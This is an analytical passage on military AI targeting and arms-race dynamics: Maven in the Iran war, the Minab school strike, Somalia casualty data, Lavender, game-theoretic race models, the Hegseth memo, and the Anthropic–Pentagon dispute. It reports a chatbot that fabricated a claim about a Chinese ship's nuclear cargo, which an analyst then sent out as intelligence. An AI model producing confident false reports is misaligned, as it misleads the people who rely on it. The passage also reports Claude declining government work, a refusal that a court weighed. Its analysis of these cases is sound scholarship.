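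The war's outcome is weak evidence against AI targeting. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and got indecisive results without Maven. O'Connor notes that American leaders made similar remarks about running short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan. A better way of finding targets helps an army most when a shortage of targets is its main constraint. In Iran it seems to have removed that shortage within weeks, which left the harder problem of turning destruction into a settlement. Stanley said the department is good at the tactical uses of AI but had not built the supply chains to sustain strikes at that pace for months or years.

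### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, including 120 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who reported at least 168 deaths, including more than 100 children under 12. A commentary in Lawfare puts the toll at 175 or more.

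The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved, and reports attribute the error to intelligence years out of date. By late November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation.

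AI's role is much less clear. Nothing public shows whether Maven proposed the school as a target, raised its priority, or only displayed an entry that people had made years earlier. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame humans. Klare reports a preliminary finding of outdated maps and weak human supervision. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the military missed a note that identified the building as a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But some of the reports O'Connor draws on include over-reliance on AI among the causes.

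These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a building is recorded as part of a naval base, a search will score it that way, however good the software is. People made the record and failed to check it. But AI changed the pace of the campaign, and the pace affects how much checking people can do. Feldstein argues that operators have too little time to make sure each target is legitimate.

Speed also multiplies mistakes when accuracy stays the same. Suppose one target in a hundred is wrong. A campaign against 1,000 targets then includes ten mistaken strikes, and a campaign against 13,000 includes 130. To keep the number of mistakes at ten, the larger campaign would have to cut its error rate to less than one in a thousand.

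### Evidence on accuracy from other wars

The most systematic attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. According to Manson's book, the Pentagon brought Maven to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. The study compared alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The numbers below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which is calculated from them.

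| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

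Neither part of the increase can safely be attributed to Maven. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Each of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. It is also unclear how much the troops used the software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that operators in Somalia found early Maven useless and disconnected it.

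Shabibi accepts that other causes contributed, and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven made things worse. A comparison of two periods in one country could hardly show that without a list of the strikes that used Maven.

Even for a single strike, AI's role can be hard to establish. A US official credited Maven with helping to find targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024. One of the strikes killed a young man named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had used it in targeting.

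Manson reports that the first models did poorly in new terrain, correctly detecting objects less than 30 percent of the time, and at times less than 10 percent. Even a correct detection can lead to an attack on the wrong people. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people in it were wrongly judged to be a threat.

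The best-known error figures for a system that ranks people come from Gaza. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the Israeli army's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had checked several hundred cases by hand and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 90 percent held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking the target's sex would have caught very few of them. The Israeli army denies that it uses AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources.

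### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) reports that a single AI error in intelligence work nearly caused a confrontation between nuclear powers. The story relies on four anonymous sources.

In the spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst in a US special operations command was investigating a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest that had come from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

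Commanders treated the report as they would any other. The United States had gone to war vowing to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so a shipment of components was especially alarming. The military planned to stop the ship and put armed personnel aboard. Aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They found that a chatbot had supplied the report's contents and misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation and the ship continued on its voyage.

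One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The second claim is a judgement, since China might only have protested a boarding, and the officials did catch the mistake. CNN did not say what the ship was actually carrying or where it was going, according to The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

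The incident shows the risk of using a language model's answer when nothing scores it. There was no automatic way to test the chatbot's claim about the ship's cargo; someone would have had to inspect the ship. The only check was the analyst's judgement, and the second use of AI made later checks less likely because it made a guess look like a finished report.

Some evidence suggests that such checks weaken with use. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on them even when they knew the results were wrong. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the military has no common rules for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. Officials had time for a second look in this case because it involved a ship at sea, but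 they might not have time after a report that a missile is about to launch.

### The case for AI targeting

Defenders of these systems can argue first that AI makes their own side's crews safer. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan says the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A warning about an air-defence missile is useless after half an hour, so faster delivery can help crews survive. Defenders can also cite demand within the military. The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, Harper reports, although part of that growth reflects a decision by the Pentagon's leaders to spread the system to every command.

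Defenders also argue that a military with better information fights fewer wars and harms fewer civilians in them. Asked about the Somalia study, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when they happen. The deterrence claim is hard to reconcile with 2026, when Maven did not prevent a war and made it easier to wage one at a high pace.

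AI might help protect civilians, because people make terrible targeting errors unaided. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, more than died at Minab. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) examined thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find their causes. In one, a pilot attached information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces there. Software could catch that kind of mismatch. It could also compare a target's file with recent satellite images, and so might have detected a wall that had separated a school from a naval base for a decade.

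The Lawfare commentary blames Minab on how the military chooses targets, and argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, partly agrees, but told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* similarly argues that designers tune AI targeting systems to nominate targets rather than to limit harm. Defenders of military AI are probably right that it could make targeting more accurate, but most of the evidence from its use so far is about speed.

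AI search has given the United States a tactical advantage, mainly in the speed of its operations and the safety of its crews. Nobody has shown that it made targeting more accurate, and it did not bring victory in Iran. Premise 1 requires only that AI search give some advantage, but the smaller the advantage, the less a state gives up by going without it.

Most of the record also comes from campaigns in which one side controlled the air, while the argument is about rivals who use AI search against each other. Shanahan has predicted that algorithms will compete directly within 20 years. The war in Ukraine is the closest example so far, and the results reported there are more modest than those from Iran. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets. Maven has helped Ukraine strike Russian forces but failed to anticipate key battlefield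 events, according to OECD's *US Military's Project Maven AI Causes Harm and Faces Limitations in Ukraine* (2024), a brief AI-generated entry in an incident database. A system that can find tanks in images may still be poor at predicting what their commanders intend to do.

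## Does rivalry push states towards AI search?

AI search made American targeting much faster in Iran but did not win the war. A state might reasonably decline an advantage of that size if it came with a serious risk. According to premise 2, states cannot decline it, because going without AI search while a rival has it would be too dangerous for any of them.

### The security dilemma

Suppose a country fears a missile attack from its neighbour, so it builds software that finds missile launchers in satellite images. It would destroy the launchers only if war had already begun, but the neighbour cannot know that. Because its launchers are now easier to destroy, the neighbour builds more of them, moves them more often or buys similar software. The first country then faces more missiles in more places and is less safe than before, although neither side wanted a fight.

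The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. It does not arise when one state really plans to attack, since the other is then right to arm. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, because a state that waits may lose, and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A minefield threatens only people who cross the border, while a tank division may also threaten those who stay on their own side.

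Rivals will find it hard to tell whether AI search is for defence or attack, because the same program can find launchers for either purpose. They will also find it hard to judge how good the program is. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, made this point to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. A state can count its rival's aircraft and decide not to fight, but it has no good way to compare two drone-swarm algorithms without fighting a war.

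Research is even harder to observe. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the cost of two ways to search for a code-breaking method. A team of half a dozen mathematicians might spend a million dollars for each promising idea. AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, or less than a dollar each. At that price, a search is worth running even if each AI-generated idea is a hundred thousand times less likely to work, provided that checking the ideas is cheap. The paper concludes that the United States must run such searches on a large scale, because it cannot otherwise know what its rivals might find.

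This reasoning describes an almost pure security dilemma. A laboratory that looks for ways to detect its own country's submarines, in order to protect them, also learns how to detect the enemy's. It is also hard to see what evidence could count against running the search. Generous and colleagues expect other countries to keep any breakthrough secret, so a rival that has found nothing looks the same as one that has found a great deal.

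### The deployment game

The security dilemma explains why states feel pressure to adopt a weapon, but not how much risk they would accept to get it. A simple game helps with that. Two rival states each decide whether to deploy an AI weapon. A state that deploys against a restrained rival gains 10, and the rival loses 10. If both deploy or both refrain, neither gains. Each deployment also adds a 4 percent chance of a disaster, such as an accidental war, which costs each side L. If both deploy, the chance is 8 percent. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.)

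If L is 100, each deployment costs each side 4 on average, and the expected results are:

| | B refrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −14, B: 6 |
| **A deploys** | A: 6, B: −14 | A: −8, B: −8 |

If B refrains, A gets 6 by deploying and 0 by refraining. If B deploys, A gets −8 by deploying and −14 by refraining. A therefore does better by deploying in either case, and the same is true for B. If both deploy, each expects −8, although both could have had 0 by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* uses the same structure to present the argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and then rejects that argument. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field.

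The trap exists because each state ignores the harm it does to the other. When A deploys alone, A gains 6 and B loses 14, so together they are 8 worse off.

Whether rivalry pushes states to deploy depends on how bad the disaster would be. Whatever its rival does, a state gains 10 − 0.04L by deploying, which is positive only if L is below 250. At an L of 300, deploying is worth −2, so both states refrain even without any trust or treaty between them. The worst results come just below the threshold. At an L of 240, deploying is still worth 0.4, so both states deploy and each expects to lose 19.2.

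This is a problem for the larger argument because it puts premises 2 and 4 in tension. If premise 4 is true and another use of force on a nuclear scale would end society, L is enormous. The more certain leaders are that a disaster would end society, the less incentive they have to deploy a weapon that might cause one.

Premises 2 and 4 are consistent because premise 2 concerns what leaders do, premise 4 concerns what would happen, and leaders can be wrong about what would happen. The threshold of 250 is the gain divided by the added risk, or 10 / 0.04. A leader who puts the added risk at 0.1 percent instead of 4 percent has a threshold of 10,000, and so will deploy even when the possible disaster is far worse. Leaders can easily underestimate the risk when nobody has data on it, especially if a weapon arrives as many software updates, none of which seems dangerous enough to refuse.

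Leaders can also knowingly accept a tiny chance of an unlimited loss. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recount in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. Teller's calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945, which the Americans carried out anyway. They had started the project partly because they feared a German bomb, but they continued it after Germany surrendered, two months before the test.

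The tension also disappears if a restrained state loses 40, not 10, when its rival deploys alone, perhaps because the rival could then dictate terms. The gain from deploying alone is still 10, and L is 500, so each deployment lowers each side's payoff by 20. If the rival refrains, a state gets −10 by deploying and 0 by refraining. If the rival deploys, it gets −40 by deploying and −60 by refraining. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does, a situation game theorists call an assurance game. A state loses 10 by deploying needlessly and 20 by failing to match its rival, so it should deploy if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than one in three.

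The assurance game comes closest to what Herz described, because two states that would both rather refrain may deploy out of mistrust. Inspections can help by lowering the probability each side assigns to the other deploying to below one in three. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by deploying even when it knows its rival is refraining, so inspections help only as part of an agreement that punishes cheating.

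### How careful will a racing state be?

States also choose how carefully to develop a weapon. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice for teams racing to build the first transformative AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

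Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made its own project more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

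and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, four out of five do. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, none do.

Surprisingly, if both teams in the two-team example know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. The leading team can then be only as careful as its lead permits, since the second team could otherwise overtake it by cutting corners on safety. A narrow lead permits very little care.

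The effect of information on a race depends on what the states learn. Information helped in the assurance game because evidence that a rival is holding back can calm a race. Evidence that a rival is close behind can speed it up, and an inspection regime might well reveal both kinds.

The model fits most military AI poorly because it assumes that only the first AI built matters. The United States used Maven first, but a country that builds similar software five years later still gets most of the benefit. The model fits better if a slight lead could decide a war, as it might if one side learned to locate every enemy submarine. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large chance of victory.

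Stafford and colleagues add the option of waiting. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time, and in each period a state can either wait or deploy a stronger or safer version. They find that making a technology safer can raise the total risk, because states become more willing to use it. In the deployment game, for example, both states refrain when L is 300 and the risk from each deployment is 4 percent, so there is no chance of disaster. If engineers halve the risk to 2 percent, a state that deploys gains 10 against an expected loss of 6, so both states deploy and the total chance of disaster rises to 4 percent. Halving the risk again brings the total down to 2 percent. Safety work therefore raises the total risk when it leads states to deploy, and lowers it when they would have deployed anyway. Bitter enemies are more likely to deploy anyway, so in the model safety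 work is more likely to help them than to help moderate rivals.

In the same model, a state far behind gives up, while a hostile state only a little behind has the most reason to cut corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If China is in that position, American limits on chip exports, which are meant to keep it behind, could make it less careful. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. This resembles the treaty under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear power. When the rewards of leading are high, however, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow.

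### Bostrom's urn

Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the 2013 race model, later described a wider danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck, since people keep drawing without knowing what is left in the urn and cannot put a ball back.

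One of Bostrom's black balls is a "safe first strike", a technology that lets a powerful state destroy its rival without suffering much in return. It would bring p, the chance of retaliation in the deterrence formula p × C > G, close to zero. Even a state with no wish to attack would then be tempted to, because its rival could do the same and only the state that struck first would be safe. Nuclear weapons have not had this effect between the major powers, largely because submarines are hard to find.

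In the deployment game, L falls on both sides. If a first strike is safe, L falls almost entirely on the victim, so fear of it no longer holds the attacker back, and rivalry could quite easily lead to mass death. But if premise 4 is true, a first strike would not be safe, because it would end the attacker's society too. The danger then is that a leader wrongly believes a first strike is safe and launches one.

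The urn illustrates the problem but gives no evidence about how many black balls it contains. It also leaves out how one invention can make another less harmful, as a vaccine does with a pathogen.

### What the United States and China are doing

The clearest official case for racing is a memorandum of 9 January 2026 by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. It sets out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what its users intend. In the deployment game, this means claiming that 10 is greater than 0.04L, though Hegseth did not estimate either quantity.

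The orders in the memo follow from that claim. The department must be able to install the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. One of seven leading projects is to build AI agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out strikes, and another is to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech launching the strategy that barriers in areas such as testing and evaluation now counted as "operational risks".

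The memo is good evidence that the Pentagon's leaders think in terms of rivalry, or at least find it useful to talk that way, but weaker evidence that rivalry is why they want AI. It also gives three million military and civilian staff access to AI models and orders agents for routine office work, which a large organisation might do even if it had no enemy. Rivalry probably explains the Pentagon's hurry and its willingness to waive tests better than it explains why the Pentagon is adopting AI.

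For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that funding for one little-known office for autonomous weapons would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Part of that increase is bookkeeping because, as a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, the request puts all the department's work on unmanned systems under one heading for the first time.

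Most of the drone money would not go to AI search either. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) lists $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack. Only $4.5 billion, about 8 percent, would go to "collaborative autonomy", the item that sounds closest to machines making decisions.

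Congress had not approved the money by mid-October, and Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) called the prospects of the special bill containing it "tenuous". The Senate's bill has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* still justifies the bill's spending by the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but objects to relying on one-time payments.

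SIPRI estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military overall in 2025 and the United States spent $954 billion, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The article also cites a consultancy that thinks China has spent more than the United States on buying equipment since 2022. China's official budget for 2026 rose 7 percent to $276.7 billion, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*.

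Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much of this goes to AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated from public contracts awarded in 2020 that the Chinese military probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and found that 1.9 percent of the contracts concerned AI or autonomy. The estimate is a minimum and six years old, so comparing it with the American request for 2027 would be misleading. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses more recent evidence of what China wants to buy. It examines thousands of requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, looking at AI for command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The Pentagon wants AI for the same jobs, which could be because each side is responding to the other or because both militaries separately saw the same uses for it.

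### The Anthropic dispute

Private companies build most of the AI that the Pentagon wants, so they might be able to restrain a state that won't restrain itself. A dispute in 2026 tested this. In *AI Goes to War*, Klare (2026) recounts that the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. In the January memo, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic wanted its terms to exclude the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company supported using AI to defend democracies but that these two uses could undermine democratic values.

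Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to use AI for domestic surveillance and that humans would still oversee unmanned weapons, but that a company could not set the rules. On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the department bar the company's products from military contracts.

In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one of the laws was invalid and unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on two incidents. Claude had declined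 to help researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, even though Anthropic had no hostile intent. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

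The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

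The dispute suggests that one company's refusal does little to restrain a government that has other suppliers. Similarly, when Google withdrew from Maven in 2018, Palantir took over the work. It is less clear that the dispute supports premise 2. The Pentagon won in Washington on grounds of reliability and control, not on the risk of falling behind China. It also gave up a model it had just used in a war rather than accept two limits on uses it said it did not intend. A state desperate for every advantage might have accepted them, though having three other companies under contract made the loss easier to bear.

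### Is this an arms race?

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong description. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre said that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and that the United States and China are competing to adopt it. In Scharre's view, the winner will be the military that works out how to use AI, rather than the one that gets it first or spends the most. For example, several armies had tanks and aircraft before any of them had worked out how to use these weapons.

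This objection to the phrase is sound, but premise 2 still holds. The premise is that rivalry makes states use AI search, and competing to adopt AI is a form of rivalry. A small share of the budget is also weak evidence against the premise when a search costs a few hundred dollars. The share may be growing, too. The request for AI infrastructure alone is about 3 percent of the $1.45 trillion the administration wants for defence in 2027.

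Scharre also warns of an arms race in speed. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States should respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made faster but worse decisions. Scharre compares the problem to high-frequency trading, where algorithms act within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can halt a war that way. Commanders who want to keep humans in control might still hand decisions to machines because the enemy had done so.

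If AI is too unreliable to help, a state would do better without it, whatever its rivals do. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that hurried adoption could leave the United States weaker against China, because its forces would depend on systems that fail and that enemies can exploit. They contrast this with the nuclear industry, for which Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk, proposed a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Hegseth's memo requires monthly reports on how fast the department deploys AI systems but sets no comparable limit on how often those systems may fail.

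If their objection is right, the gain in the deployment game is less than 10 and may even be negative. With a gain of 2, the threshold for L falls from 250 to 50. But states act on the gain they expect, and a military may not learn that its software is fragile until an enemy defeats it. So unreliability weakens the case for racing more than it weakens the prediction that states will race.

Armed forces are also slow to change, even when they are openly competing with a rival. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field huge numbers of cheap drones to counter China. By 2025 it had stalled for lack of steady funding and a permanent home, and the department folded it into the office that is now requesting $54.6 billion, according to Defense One (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the military is slow to buy new technology and to learn from recent battles.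 Still, the Pentagon responded to Replicator's failure by requesting far more money, as one would expect if the pressure had continued. Slow adoption gives states more time to agree on limits, though it gives them no reason to do so.

### Can states choose otherwise?

*Against racing to AGI* argues that it is a mistake to treat a rival's choice as something to predict, as the games above do, because a state that races makes its rivals more likely to race. Racing may be sensible if a rival is certain to race anyway, but the paper argues that such certainty is implausible and that offers of cooperation and carefully designed threats can change what the rival does. Khlaaf and West similarly describe the lowering of safety standards in the name of a race with China as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

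How much talk of an AI race matters depends on which game the states are in. In the assurance game, it can change a state's decision. A state that puts the chance of its rival deploying at 20 percent should refrain, but a speech in the rival's capital about winning the AI race could raise that estimate past one in three, the point at which the state should deploy too. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, talk makes no difference, because deploying is better for each state whatever the other does. Talk can matter if the game is repeated, since each state can then reward the other's restraint. States do deal with each other repeatedly, but this kind of cooperation requires each to notice when the other cheats, which is difficult because software is easy to hide.

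States have turned down weapons before. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and a 1972 convention banned such weapons. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. Generous and colleagues mention that the United States has developed many strategic options it chose not to deploy.

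These cases show that rivalry does not compel states to adopt every weapon they can build, but they are an imperfect guide to AI search. Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because they are hard to control on a battlefield and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. In the deployment game, the gain was so small that a modest risk outweighed it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention but secretly expanded its own programme, which shows that a state may break a promise nobody can check. Software that finds targets has a clear military use, and checking that a rival has none would be harder than finding a biological weapons factory.

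States are more likely to hold back from uses of AI that add little military advantage but a large shared risk. The obvious example is letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and American and Chinese leaders have at least begun to discuss human control of that decision. Air and missile defences offer a precedent for such restraint. Scharre told Rodriguez that since at least the 1980s some countries have had defences that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a human decision, for attacks too fast for people to handle. Their crews have rarely used them that way in a conflict.

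## Which AI weapons could kill on a nuclear scale?

Rivalry over AI search would be much less alarming if the resulting weapons could kill only a few hundred people at a time. According to premise 3, AI search can lead to nuclear-scale harm, either by helping to start a nuclear war or directly, through an AI weapon that kills tens of thousands of people in one attack. The serious candidates for such a weapon are swarms of armed drones, cyberattacks, and chemical or biological agents designed with AI's help.

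### The definition of 1948

In 1948, the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to establish which weapons fell outside its remit. The definition lists atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also includes any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other listed weapons, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990).

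A weapon could meet the 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction and still fall well short of nuclear-scale harm, because the definition's final phrase lets a new weapon qualify by matching a chemical weapon. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a paper for the US Air Force, estimates that gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, but those deaths came from many attacks over several years. The deadliest gas attack on civilians, by Iraq on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, killed up to 5,000 people.

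Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, thinks the comparison is useless because a chemical weapon can do as little harm as a handgun. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov, for example, with a poisoned pellet from an umbrella. This argument seems too hasty, since the commission presumably meant what such weapons can do in war, not the least harm one has ever done. But the commission gave no number for how destructive a weapon must be, so people can read the text correctly and still disagree about a new weapon.

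Since 1996 the General Assembly has returned to the clause every three years. In the UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017), member states declared that they were determined to prevent new weapons of this kind. They asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, to keep the matter under review and to recommend talks on particular weapons when necessary. The resolution bans nothing by itself, because the forum would first have to identify a weapon and states would then have to negotiate. According to the Belarusian state news agency BelTA's *В ООН принята резолюция Беларуси о предотвращении появления новых видов оружия* (2026), Belarus proposed the newest version, China and Russia co-sponsored it, and the Assembly's disarmament committee backed it in November 2026 with 177 votes in favour.

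The Assembly has dealt with AI in separate resolutions. In December 2025, it adopted one on military AI by 167 votes to 5 and another demanding human control of nuclear command systems by 118 to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Russia and the United States voted against both, although Russia sponsors a promise to prevent new weapons of mass destruction. Russian diplomats may think AI weapons don't belong in that category, or they may prefer a promise that doesn't name specific weapons.

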